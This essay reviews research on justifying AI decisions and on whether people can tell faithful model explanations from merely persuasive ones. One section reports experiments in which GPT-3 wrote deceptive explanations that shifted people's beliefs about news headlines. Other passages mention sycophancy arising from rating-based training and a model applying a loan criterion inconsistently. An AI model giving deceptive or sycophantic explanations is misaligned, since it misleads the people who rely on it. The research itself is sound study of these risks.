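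Detecting such an influence takes many more cases than any applicant has. According to Arcuschin and colleagues, 1,600 pairs give a good chance of detecting a shift of about 3 points when testing a single factor, but searching through many factors requires larger shifts or more pairs. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) uses 24,024 pairs of candidates who differ only in whether their names are distinctively Black or White. A lender or employer could run such a test on its own model, as could an auditor with the same access. An applicant has only one decision and one set of reasons, which may all be true of her and would read the same if her religion had decided the outcome.

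## Can an output be justified if its true cause is unknown?

A decision can be right even when nobody knows what led a model to make it. For example, a hospital might use a patient's medical records and its rules for allocating organs to show that he belongs low in the queue for a kidney, without examining the model that ranked him. Some philosophers think the hospital owes the patient only this kind of argument. Others think he also needs to know what determined his place, partly because the hospital could often have found an equally good argument for a different place.

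### Motivating and normative reasons

A person's motivating reason for doing something is what moved her to do it. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing it, as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon put it. When people act well, the two are often the same, but they can differ.

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) give the example of John, who suspects that he has a blood-borne disease and gives blood at a donation van because he knows the service will test it and tell him the result. This explains what he did but doesn't justify it, since his doctor could have tested him without putting any patient at risk. Conversely, a loan officer might approve an application to please a friend when the applicant happens to be an excellent risk. The applicant's creditworthiness then justifies the loan, but it doesn't explain why the officer approved it.

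A model has no motives in the ordinary sense, so the nearest equivalent of its motivating reason is whatever determined the output. Babic and colleagues argue that methods such as LIME and SHAP are presented as revealing this but do not, because a surrogate fitted afterwards shows only one way of reaching the same output. At a 2022 panel described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, Babic compared such methods to a court clerk who explains a refusal of parole by saying that the prisoner wore an orange shirt. A justification is meant to give only normative reasons, which people can supply without examining how the model works.

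### The appeal court and the kidney queue

Babic and colleagues compare justifying an output to the work of an appeal court. In American federal courts, appeal judges generally accept the facts as the trial court found them and look for legal errors. They assess the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion and don't try to discover what moved her, even if they suspect that she favours the police because she used to be a prosecutor. Several sound legal arguments may lead to the same result, and the judge may not know which considerations moved her. Babic and colleagues argue that if courts can accept her decision by assessing the reasons given for it, we can accept a model's output in the same way.

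Trust doesn't always require understanding. Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully knowing how it works, and patients trust it because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them.

In the main example, a model has placed a patient called Tom low in a queue for kidneys. To justify his place, someone would have to compare him with the other patients on how badly he needs a kidney, how likely a transplant is to succeed, how well he would cope with surgery and how many years of healthy life he could expect. They might also hold that his race, ethnicity or religion must not count, whatever the consequences. A list of SHAP values would not provide any of this reasoning.

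Babic and colleagues then imagine a queue of 100. The 50 Black patients are in their twenties and in good health, and the 50 White patients are in their fifties and in poor health. The model puts all the White patients first, and Tom, who is Black, is 57th. They find it hard to see how his place could be justified. But if a series of coin tosses had produced this order, one could argue that the procedure was fair despite the result. (They think that a lottery could be acceptable for urgently distributing scarce vaccines, but would ordinarily be wrong for organs.)

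On their account, an adequate justification is an acceptable ethical argument for how using the model distributes expected benefits and harms. The argument may appeal to the process, the outcomes or both, with the balance depending on the context. They conclude that people can trust a model without being able to explain it, provided it is both reliable and justifiable.

### Where causes still matter

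This account seems right about outcomes. We can use patients' records and outcomes to check whether a queue gives kidneys to those who will benefit most, even if we don't know what happened inside the model.

A justification that appeals to the process also includes claims about what happened. For example, coin tosses justify Tom's place only if somebody tossed a coin. Likewise, the principle that race must never count concerns what the model uses, so good medical grounds for putting Tom 57th would not show that he would still have been 57th if he were White. A paired test could support that claim, but the justification would then rest on an observation as well as a moral argument.

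The appeal-court analogy has a similar limit. Babic and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would be relevant on appeal. A bribed judge can still write a flawless opinion, so the bribe would be irrelevant if only the quality of her reasons mattered. It matters partly because she might have written an equally good opinion for the other side if that side had paid more.

American courts also examine whether lawyers' stated reasons are their real ones during jury selection. Lawyers may remove some prospective jurors without giving a reason, but not because of race or sex. Under the test that Offit (2022) describes, a lawyer who objects to a removal first presents evidence that suggests discrimination. The other lawyer may then offer a neutral reason, and the objecting lawyer can still argue that the real reason was discrimination. A reason that would have justified the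 removal is therefore not enough if it wasn't the real one.

Another difference is that the trial judge writes her own opinion, whereas someone at the hospital has to write the justification for a model's ranking of patients after seeing the result. Babic and colleagues do not regard this as a problem in itself, because normative reasons can be valid no matter when someone states them. They also note that an appeal reviews an existing justification, while a patient like Tom may be asking for the first one.

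### Why they doubt that a machine can do the justifying

LIME and SHAP produce their results automatically, but Babic and colleagues think that people should write justifications, at least for now, because facts alone cannot determine which ethical principles to adopt. A model can learn what most people believe is right, but that belief can be wrong. Their example is slavery, which would have been wrong even if everyone had supported it.

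They make the same objection to the Moral Machine project, in which participants chose whom a self-driving car should save and researchers drew moral conclusions from the most common preferences. They prefer reflective equilibrium, a process of deliberation that adjusts both moral principles and public intuitions until they agree.

This argument works against letting a machine decide which reasons are good, but it is less effective against letting one draft the reasons, which language models already do fluently. Someone would still have to judge the draft for every decision that needs a justification. Babic and colleagues reduce that work by limiting which decisions need one. Nobody needs a justification for each trade that a financial algorithm makes, but people may have a right to one when a decision allocates something scarce, such as medical care. For cases in between, a person could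 apply for a justification.

They give several purposes for such a duty. It makes decision-makers commit to a statement that others can challenge, it prompts society to reconsider its criteria, and it shows respect for the person who loses out. They reject using justifications to placate people. If that were the best reason to offer justifications in some setting, they say, we might have to reconsider offering them there.

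### Reliability instead of reasons

A model's record might also justify relying on it. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes two versions of this view from medicine. In 2019 the ethicist Alex John London argued that doctors often use treatments nobody fully understands, and that insisting on explainable but less accurate models could leave diseases undiagnosed. In 2021 Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argued that a doctor may trust a chemotherapy dose recommended by a model if the process behind it usually gives trustworthy results.

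Reliability in Durán and Jongsma's sense requires more than a high score on a test. A program designed to detect criminality from photographs of faces might score well but would still fail their standard, because expert knowledge does not support the idea that facial structure indicates criminality.

The reliability view is most convincing when a prediction can turn out to be true or false, such as a prediction that a patient will die within a year. Doctors cannot check Tom's place in the queue in this way, because deciding which place is correct already requires a moral judgement. Predicting when patients will die also raises the question of whether to tell them, as Babic and colleagues point out, and neither accuracy nor an explanation of the model would settle it.

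Buijsman makes a different objection, which applies even if only outcomes matter. People usually make the final decision, so an accurate model may not lead to accurate decisions. In one study he cites, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Those who worked alone were right 55.5% of the time. Others could revise their answers after seeing those of a model with 86% accuracy, but they were right only 53.9% of the time. When they disagreed with the model, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases.

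People can also rely on a model too much. In another study, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with an AI system's help. The recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate. They also spent less time on the task, which suggests they had stopped checking.

Buijsman also argues that mistakes are harder to correct when the reasoning behind them is unknown. An applicant may accept all the facts in her file but think the lender drew the wrong conclusion from them, and she can't rebut its reasoning without knowing what it was. Developers have a similar difficulty when they try to prevent a mistake from repeating. A system that looks better when a hospital installs it might therefore lead to worse decisions over the years.

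Buijsman admits that in most experiments, showing people feature-importance scores or counterfactuals did little or nothing to solve these problems. He notes that participants also got no better at predicting the model's outputs, and infers that the methods had not really explained the model. A few studies with explanations designed for a particular task did find that people relied on the system more appropriately. His inference is reasonable, but it makes his position hard to test, because one could always say that an explanation that didn't help was not a proper explanation. The evidence that accurate models can lead to poor decisions is stronger than the evidence that explanations would fix this.

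### Knowing enough to speak up

Even if a model placed everyone in the kidney queue correctly, Tom might still have a complaint if nobody would tell him which factors had counted. In 2022, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argued for a right to explanation based on what she calls informed self-advocacy. Buijsman describes this as being able to present one's interests, to plan around a system's rules to achieve one's goals, and to hold people to account for mistakes or unfairness.

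A justification alone may not be enough to reveal an error or show someone what would change the result. For example, a clerk might record Tom's age as 72 instead of 27, and the hospital might tell him that it gave priority to patients who would gain the most years of life. Tom may agree with this respectable normative reason, but to discover the error he needs to know that the model used his age and what age it had for him. Likewise, a refused borrower who wants to apply again needs to know what would change the result, and she can't learn that from a general defence of prudent lending.

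Vredenburgh's argument doesn't require a mechanistic explanation. Tom could find the error from an accurate statement of the inputs that made the difference, even if he learned nothing about how the model combined them. But the statement would have to be faithful, because if it cited his age when his age hadn't affected his place, correcting his age wouldn't change his place.

### Choosing reasons to fit a decision

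The view that normative reasons are enough depends on people using those reasons to test a decision rather than to make it look justified. In *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004) report six experiments on hiring and college admissions in which people could choose their reasons freely. Participants let race or sex influence their choice between candidates, then justified the choice by exaggerating the value of whichever qualifications their preferred candidate had. This let them appear unbiased to themselves and to others.

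*Implicit Bias in the Courtroom* (2012) describes one of the set-ups. Participants played the manager of a construction company who had to fill a senior post. One candidate had more education and the other had more experience, so participants could give a respectable reason for choosing either one.

It also describes a similar experiment by Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen, in which participants chose between a man and a woman for police chief. The researchers varied which candidate was well educated and which was streetwise. Participants favoured the man in both versions, and they rated education as more important when he had it. They even gave more weight to having children when the man was the parent.

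*Negotiating Peremptory Challenges* reports a jury selection experiment by Samuel Sommers and Michael Norton in which participants' choices varied with the race of the prospective jurors. But 96% of participants said their most important reason was either one juror's familiarity with police misconduct or another's scepticism about statistics.

We should be cautious about saying which group such biases favour. Tierney, Hardy and colleagues point out in *Creative destruction in science* that many findings in psychology and management have failed to replicate, and they chose rationalised discrimination in hiring as one of the subjects to re-test. The argument about justification holds whichever group is favoured, because it requires only that people can adjust their criteria to suit a choice that something else has influenced, and that they may do this without realising it.

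Language models can produce the same pattern, as when Claude treated the same debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one loan application and tolerable in another. A hospital official who must defend a queue after seeing it faces a similar situation. The official could defend even the queue that puts Tom behind 50 White patients, because those patients are in poor health and the hospital could say that it treats the sickest first. Babic and colleagues use the same criterion in another example, about a flu outbreak.

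A single good reason may prove little. Suppose an employer compares a man and a woman on five qualifications, and each of them is equally likely to be stronger on any one, independently of the others. The man will be weaker on all five in only one case out of 32, or (1/2)⁵, so an employer who always chose the man could cite a real advantage in the other 31. If we had thought there was a 10% chance that the employer worked this way, reading one letter that gives a good reason should lower our estimate only to about 9.7%. In reality, strong candidates tend to be strong in several ways, so a biased employer would somewhat more often have no good reason to cite.

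The reason in the letter may still be a good one, because the man may have more experience and experience may matter. But the letter doesn't show that a woman with the same experience would have got the job.

### Applying the same reasons to everyone

A defender of justification can reply that reasons have to be consistent. If education justifies choosing the man this week, it should count equally for a woman next week. Babic and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first, finds that most of them are White, and switches to treating the poorest first. The two groups together may be racially balanced, but the hospital has changed its rationale halfway. They say it should at least be open about the switch and the reasons for it, and that those reasons might also need justifying.

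To check consistency, we need the reasons in a form precise enough to apply to other cases. Suppose that an employer says it values both education and experience. Let *w* be the number of years of education that one year of experience is worth. The employer chooses the man in three contests:

| Woman's advantage | Man's advantage | Stated reason | Choosing the man is consistent if |
|---|---|---|---|
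| 3 years of experience | 4 years of education | His education | *w* is below 1.33 |
| 2 years of education | 4 years of experience | His experience | *w* is above 0.5 |
| 4 years of education | 2 years of experience | His experience | *w* is above 2 |

The first two decisions are consistent with any value of *w* between 0.5 and 1.33, even though one letter praises education and the other experience. The third decision requires *w* to be above 2, so no single value fits all three. Someone who saw only the wording of the letters could have wrongly concluded that the first two decisions conflict, and could not have told that the third was the problem.

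The employer might now say that the third man also had better references. With enough criteria added afterwards, almost any set of choices will fit some rule. The check is therefore much more informative if the employer commits to a rule in advance, or if the rule that fits past decisions also predicts new ones.

Zerilli (2022) argues in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that an explanation which misdescribes a model's computation may still be enough to assess whether a decision was justified. The explanation should have roughly the form of the reasons people give for their actions, and it should track the system's behavior well enough to help predict it. He draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who suggested treating a chess computer as a player who knows the rules and wants to win. Treating it this way reveals nothing about the circuits, but it lets an observer narrow 20 or 30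 legal moves down to about four likely ones.

Under Zerilli's second condition, a reason such as "her debts were too high" has to predict what happens to other people with high debts, which excludes reasons invented for a single case. A wrong reason can still meet the condition, because debt may merely be correlated with the input that the model used.

Checking for consistency also takes many cases, including those of people who got what they wanted. A person's judgement varies from day to day, and so may a language model's output, so a few contradictions could be accidental. Imagine 200 contests between a man and a woman, one of whom has more education and the other more experience:

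| | More educated candidate chosen | More experienced candidate chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Man has more education | 80 | 20 |
| Woman has more education | 20 | 80 |

The employer favored education in 100 contests and experience in the other 100, so its letters would suggest a balanced approach. Sorting the contests by sex shows that it chose the man in 160 of the 200. A rejected woman has only her own letter, so she cannot sort the contests this way.

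Models are easier to check than people in one respect, because a paired test can swap the two candidates' sexes, whereas a manager would remember the candidates. If the choice regularly follows the sex and not the qualifications, the stated reasons did not determine it. The reply about consistency therefore depends on observing what changes the output. Babic and colleagues could accept that, because they object to surrogates passed off as the model's reasons, and a paired test doesn't need a surrogate.

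Consistency cannot show that a rule is good. The lender that refused every part-time worker was consistent. An employer that wanted to hire men could also set *w* high before seeing any applications, if it knew that men in the trade tended to have more experience. We would then have to ask whether a year of experience is worth that much in the job, which is again a question about normative reasons.

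### Publishing and contesting the norms

Some researchers have proposed ways to make the justification of a system checkable by outsiders. In 2021 Michele Loi, Andrea Ferrario and Eleonora Viganò suggested a standard called design publicity. According to Buijsman, who has proposed a similar framework himself, the idea is that people should know what a system is for, how its designers translated that goal into technical specifications, and how well the system achieves it. For the kidney queue, this might mean publishing three statements:

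- The goal is to gain as many years of healthy life as possible, without regard to race.
- The model ranks patients by the healthy years that each is predicted to gain from a transplant.
- In tests, the predictions were wrong by a certain amount on average, and by similar amounts for each racial group.

Critics could attack each statement separately. A philosopher might reject the goal, a statistician might object that the predictions measure it badly, and an auditor could repeat the tests. Publishing the statements in advance would also make it hard to change the rationale unnoticed. None of this requires explaining how the model works internally.

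Buijsman thinks such frameworks help people challenge a system as a whole, but leave them poorly equipped to challenge a particular decision. The hospital could meet its published standards and still have put Tom in the wrong place. Even a model with a low average error makes some large errors, and Tom can't tell from the published figures whether his case is one of them.

In 2021, Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer proposed a procedure that starts from the individual case. As Buijsman describes it, a person who disagrees with a decision can propose a different boundary between acceptance and refusal. Defending the decision then means testing that boundary against the existing one to try to show which would be better overall.

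Suppose that a lender's stated norm is to approve any group of borrowers in which fewer than 10% default. An applicant with high debts proposes that the lender should accept people like her if they have been in the same job for over five years. If 30 of 200 such borrowers defaulted in the past, the rate is 15%, and the refusal is justified by the lender's own norm. If only 12 defaulted, the rate is 6%, and the lender should change its boundary or find a better argument. In either case, the lender can't simply pick a new reason, because it has already said what would count. (This assumes that it has lent to such borrowers before.)

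Buijsman argues that nobody knows exactly where an opaque model's existing boundary lies, so it is hard to say how the applicant's proposal differs from it or why the proposal would be better. A lender could partly get around this by running the model and the proposed rule on the same thousand applications and examining the ones on which they disagree. That would show who would gain or lose from the change and how often those people repay. It wouldn't show what caused the model to refuse this applicant, but if she only wants to know whether the refusal was right, a procedure that tests decisions against norms doesn't need to identify the cause.

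### Readable models and explainable decisions

We could avoid much of this problem by using models whose workings people can follow. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions we should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. People can read the actual rule an interpretable model uses to make decisions, whereas a surrogate only approximates the black box's rule.

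Babic and colleagues support Rudin's proposal where it is possible, but doubt that it will work for images, text and other complicated data, or that the developers of leading models will want to give up black boxes. At the 2022 panel, the computer scientist Finale Doshi-Velez also said developers sometimes use black boxes simply because they are easier to train. Giving them up may reduce accuracy less than people assume, since several studies Buijsman cites found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The case for Rudin's proposal is therefore strongest for decisions based on a modest number of recorded facts, such as many loan decisions.

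A rule can be readable without being justified. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent program that allocates organs fairly, except that it reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Everyone could see why such a patient lost his place, but nobody would think it a good reason. A readable model lets us see which reasons we have to defend.

Buijsman offers another way out, which is to keep the opaque model away from the decision that needs explaining. He gives three examples:

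- For suspected sepsis, a system proposes possible diagnoses and further tests. A doctor makes the diagnosis from the test results.
- In breast screening, one radiologist and one AI system examine each mammogram independently. If either finds something suspicious, the woman has further tests.
- A health insurer's system automatically pays claims that score highly. An employee assesses the rest without any help from AI.

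In each case, a person can explain the final decision without referring to the model, but the model still affects whose cases reach the person deciding and what evidence that person sees. If the insurer's system gave lower scores to claims from one ethnic group, those customers would wait longer for their money even if the employee eventually treated them fairly.

The proposal also assumes that people explain their own decisions faithfully, which the experiments on hiring give us reason to doubt. An employee who rejects a claim can state a reason and answer questions about it, which is an advantage for the customer. But to find out whether the employee would have accepted the same claim from someone else, the insurer has to examine many decisions, not just ask for the reason again.

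## Can people tell an accurate explanation from a merely persuasive one?

In most experiments, people cannot reliably tell the two apart. Explanations often make people more likely to follow a model's advice, but by about as much when the advice is wrong as when it is right. The clearest exception is a task in which readers could check the explanation. Researchers rarely ask participants directly whether an explanation is accurate, because someone who sees only the explanation can't know what determined the output. Most experiments instead test whether explanations help people recognise bad advice, and a few substitute random or misleading explanations for real ones.

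### Trust, perceived fairness and correct decisions

Studies of explanations measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse: trust, which is an attitude towards the model; perceived fairness, which is an opinion about how it decides; and whether people make correct decisions after seeing its advice. Researchers usually measure the first two with questionnaires. The third depends on reliance, meaning how often people follow the advice and in which cases. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) complain that many studies treat trust and reliance as the same thing, although other factors, such as time pressure, also affect whether people follow advice.

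More trust need not lead to better decisions, because people can also trust wrong advice. Imagine a loan officer who follows a model's advice 80% of the time when it is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong. Explanations then raise both figures by 10 points:

| Correct decisions out of 100 | Model is right in 80 cases | Model is right in 50 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Officer without explanations | 74 | 65 |
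| Officer with explanations | 80 | 65 |
| Always following the model | 80 | 50 |

The officer is no better at telling good advice from bad, since the two rates still differ by 30 points. Her decisions improve in the first column only because she follows a good model more often, and she would have done equally well by following it every time. So even a rise in correct decisions doesn't show that explanations helped her judge the advice.

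*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) looked at early studies in which explanations had improved people's decisions, and found that the model alone would nearly always have done better than people did with its help. In one study of deceptive hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the model's help, but the model was right 87% of the time. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) adds that explanations can make people more confident and an AI system seem more useful without improving people's decisions.

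### Judging whether a model is fair

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, asked 160 people to judge a model that predicted reoffending from the COMPAS data. Each participant read about six defendants and saw the model's predictions with one of four styles of explanation. Two styles described the model or its training data in general, giving either the weight of each feature or the reoffending rates for each category of people in the training data. The other two described the individual case, giving either the changes that would reverse the prediction or the outcomes of similar past cases. Participants then rated the fairness of the software's prediction method from 1 to 7.

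Half of the participants saw a model that counted race against black defendants, and the others saw one trained on data that the researchers had altered to reduce this bias. For two of each participant's six defendants, changing only the defendant's race would have reversed the first model's prediction.

The ratings partly reflected these differences. People rated the first model as less fair, and gave lower ratings to the predictions about those two defendants. Explanations of the individual case made the second difference clearer, especially statements that a defendant of another race would have received a different prediction. But such statements lowered the ratings only among people who already thought it unfair to use race. The third of participants who thought it was fair or had no strong view did not rate the biased model as less fair. The general explanations made people who already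 trusted machine learning more confident. A fairness rating therefore depends on the reader's prior opinions as well as on the model.

Schoeffer and colleagues tested whether such opinions lead to fairer decisions. They asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Everyone received the same advice from an AI system, which was right in eight cases. Its six mistakes followed stereotypes. It labeled three women who were professors as teachers, and three men who were teachers as professors.

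One group saw no explanation. Another saw highlighted words related to the job, such as "faculty", and a third saw highlighted words related to gender, such as "husband". Both sets of highlights were accurate, because the researchers had trained two models that used different words but gave the same advice on these biographies.

| | No explanation | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
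| Correct decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Average fairness rating (1 to 5) | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |

The differences in correct decisions could be due to chance, but the explanations affected which mistakes people made. Without explanations, people mistook women professors for teachers 19.3 percentage points more often than men professors. Explanations that showed gendered words reduced this gap to 9.7 points, while those that showed job-related words widened it. If fairness means equal error rates, the explanations with gendered words led to fairer decisions.

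However, this was because people were reacting to the mention of gender, not because they had learned to spot the system's mistakes. After seeing gendered words, they were more likely to reject the advice that a woman was a teacher, whether or not she was one. People who gave the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of the advice, compared with 31% for those who gave the highest, but they were no better at choosing which advice to override. A deployer could therefore make people more likely to accept biased advice by showing them the job-related words instead.

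### Following right and wrong advice

Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). They chose examples on which the model was about as accurate as people, so that participants could not do well just by following it. About 100 participants completed each version of the experiment. Some saw the model's answer and how confident it was, and others also saw an explanation, which was either words highlighted by LIME or text that a person had chosen or written.

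On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the model was right 84% of the time. Together they reached 89% when people saw only the model's confidence, and 88% when they also saw LIME's explanation of its answer. No type of explanation did significantly better than confidence alone on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when that answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

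On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5 points when the model was wrong. Most people could recognise the model's mistakes on those reviews without help, so they may have learned to be wary of it. Better explanations did not solve the problem on the other tasks. Passages chosen by a person did no better than LIME's highlights on the beer reviews, and the problem remained on the LSAT questions even though people wrote all the explanations.

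Many participants still valued the explanations. On the LSAT, 63% of people who saw the most popular kind of explanation said the AI's help was useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. In a survey alone, the explanations would have looked helpful, although they had not significantly improved the answers.

### Placebo explanations

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, tested explanations against a placebo, as medical trials do because patients may get better without effective treatment. They asked 796 people to compare pairs of models that predicted the prices of Airbnb listings in New York. One model in each pair was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, which made it less accurate in New York. Participants saw a chart of each model's most important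 features, or a chart of random numbers if they were in the placebo group, and picked the model they thought was more accurate.

| Source of the chart | Correct choices, 19 features | Correct choices, 8 features added |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression (a simple linear model) | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression (another simple linear model) | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

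People shown random charts, which contain no information about the models, were still right 60.2% of the time. Dinu and colleagues suggest that participants picked the model with the smaller error on the listing shown, despite instructions not to rely on this. That rule would have been right in six out of ten comparisons with the added features and five out of ten without them.

SHAP's 69.5% is almost 20 points above chance, but only about 9 points above the placebo group, which saw random charts. The ridge regression charts were accurate, but with the added features, people did 13.5 points worse with them than with random charts. The participants were mostly novices, and experts might have done better.

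Schoeffer and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which people had similar trust in a system whether they saw real explanations or placebos that conveyed nothing about it. In *HIVE* (2021), which tested real visual explanations of image classifiers, participants found 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing.

### Explanations written by language models

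Language models can turn a list of numbers, such as SHAP values, into a fluent story. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Martens and colleagues in which general users found such stories more convincing than SHAP values alone in 93% of cases. The stories also tended to improve people's understanding of the model, but did not affect whether they agreed with its decisions.

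Marusich and colleagues tested whether such text improves decisions. They gave GPT-4o information about students and workers, and asked it to predict whether each student would pass a course or each worker earned more than a certain amount. It also explained its predictions in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. They then asked 320 people to make 20 of these predictions each, showed them GPT-4o's prediction each time, and told them after each one whether they were right.

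People were about as accurate with explanations as without them. They followed GPT-4o more often when they saw a neutral explanation, and probably also when they saw a somewhat persuasive one. But they also followed its wrong predictions more often, and in some groups this increase was at least as large as the increase for its right ones. GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time, so following it more often should have made people slightly more accurate if they had remained as good at spotting its mistakes.

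| What people saw | Share who were more accurate than GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Prediction only | 30.0% |
| Neutral explanation | 31.2% |
| Somewhat persuasive explanation | 22.5% |
| Extremely persuasive explanation | 23.8% |

These differences could be due to chance. Marusich and colleagues had expected persuasive explanations to make people less accurate, but the experiment did not confirm this. The extremely persuasive text contained exaggerated language, which may have put readers off, and people who saw it took the longest to decide. GPT-4o is no longer a leading model, but newer models wrote similar explanations, so Marusich and colleagues don't expect very different results with them.

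The explanations in that study supported predictions that GPT-4o had made. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested explanations written to argue for the wrong answer. They asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system called the headline true or false, and about half of the participants also saw a reason written by GPT-3. Participants could then revise their rating. The system was wrong about half of the time.

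Deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones more than wrong labels did on their own. They also changed people's beliefs more than honest explanations did. The rating scale may account for part of this second difference, because someone who has already rated a true headline 4 can move only one point towards the truth but three points away from it. The researchers selected the explanations for quality, so the results show what a careful deceiver could achieve, not the effect of typical errors.

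Higher scores on a test of reflective thinking did not reliably protect people. People found explanations less credible when the conclusions did not follow from the reasons given. One explanation called a headline about the news channel Newsmax planning to expand true because the channel supported Donald Trump and had hired his former campaign manager. Both reasons could be correct without being evidence of an expansion. Readers who don't know the facts can take such a gap as a warning, like the inconsistencies in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

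An earlier report of the experiment, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), also included about 600 people who rated trivia. It labels one sample item, "the black box in a plane is black", as true, and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange, so these labels are the wrong way round. The error doesn't affect the headlines, but it illustrates how easily a convincing explanation can mislead even people who are checking for deception.

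None of these experiments tested whether readers could tell what had determined the model's answer. The closest evidence comes from the experiment in which Hong and Roth asked people to predict GPT-4's other answers. Explanations greatly increased people's confidence but barely improved their predictions.

### Choosing explanations that people like

If people cannot easily recognise accurate explanations, developers who choose explanations by their popularity may end up with merely persuasive ones. Herman warned that research that tests its methods on users could gradually drift this way. If a user's idea of how a model works is wrong, an explanation can, beyond a certain point, score better by matching that idea more closely and the model less accurately.

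Herman proposes two remedies. One is to produce the most faithful explanation first and adapt it to its readers in a separate step, so that researchers can assess faithfulness without asking users. The other is to state openly how much weight the user's expectations receive. Let *b*(*x*) be the model's score for an applicant, *u*(*x*) the score the user expects, and *g*(*x*) the score implied by a surrogate. Combining Herman's term for expectations with an ordinary measure of fidelity, the surrogate would minimise

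Σ (*b*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))² + *C* Σ (*u*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))²

where *C* is between 0 and 1. If the surrogate is flexible enough to fit each applicant separately, the best value is *g* = (*b* + *Cu*) / (1 + *C*). For an applicant whom the model scores at 0.2 and the user expects to score 0.8, this gives 0.2 when *C* is 0, 0.4 when *C* is 0.5 and 0.5 when *C* is 1. The formula doesn't remove the distortion, but it lets a researcher see and limit it. Choosing methods by approval ratings can have a similar effect without anyone knowing the value of *C*.

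Language models make the problem more pressing because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers. Danry and colleagues note that this can teach models to agree with users at the expense of the truth, a tendency called sycophancy. Users may also accept a less accurate model in return for explanations. Participants in *HIVE* preferred a model with explanations unless one without them was 6.2 to 10.9% more accurate.

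### Designs that make people think again

Bansal and colleagues tried showing people evidence for the model's top two answers. If a review began with praise and ended with complaints, the screen might highlight a sentence of each kind so that readers would not stop at the praise. In an adaptive version, people saw evidence for both answers only when the model was less confident than usual. The model was wrong on 7 of the 25 reviews where it was less confident and only 1 of the other 25, so a second highlight was also a sign that the model was more likely to be wrong.

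The adaptive version made people less likely to agree with the model when it was unsure. On the beer reviews, people did better with it than with one-sided explanations when the model was wrong, and better than with explanations that were always two-sided when the model was right. But their overall accuracy was not significantly higher than when they saw only the model's confidence. People who doubt the model's answer then have to find the right one themselves.

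Participants were also less likely to call the constant two-sided explanations useful. Designs that restrict access to the AI's recommendation so that people have to think for themselves have the same problem. Danry and colleagues describe an experiment on healthy eating in which three such designs reduced overreliance, but users found them more demanding. A company that chose explanations by customer satisfaction might reject both approaches.

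Another approach is to tell people how biased the model is. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 people to grant or deny parole, first without help, then with AI advice, and finally with advice and a chart of the AI's bias (the order varied between participants). The chart seemed to reduce differences in how accurately people judged black and white candidates. But the number of decisions also doubled at each stage, and small samples produce large gaps by chance. The last row below gives the average gap we would expect from people who are right 60% of the time about both groups:

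| | No help (8 decisions) | AI advice (16 decisions) | Advice and bias chart (32 decisions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Average racial gap in accuracy, in points | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap expected by chance, in points | 27 | 19 | 14 |

Chance could therefore account for the whole improvement. The calculation suggests that the different numbers of decisions would significantly affect the results, although Daish and colleagues had concluded from a simulation beforehand that they would not. People's refusals of parole were right more often with the chart, but this average is also unreliable when someone makes only a few refusals. The researchers had invented both the advice and the charts, so a test with a real model might give different results.

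The most encouraging result comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), in which people answered LSAT questions with help from a model that was right 60% of the time:

| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
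| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Unlike the loan officer in the earlier example, people who saw the language model's explanations made better use of right answers and corrected more of the wrong ones. They were the only group to do better than the model alone. The result is too large to dismiss, even though the published statistics imply a total of only 80 or 90 participants and people still failed to correct more than half of the model's mistakes.

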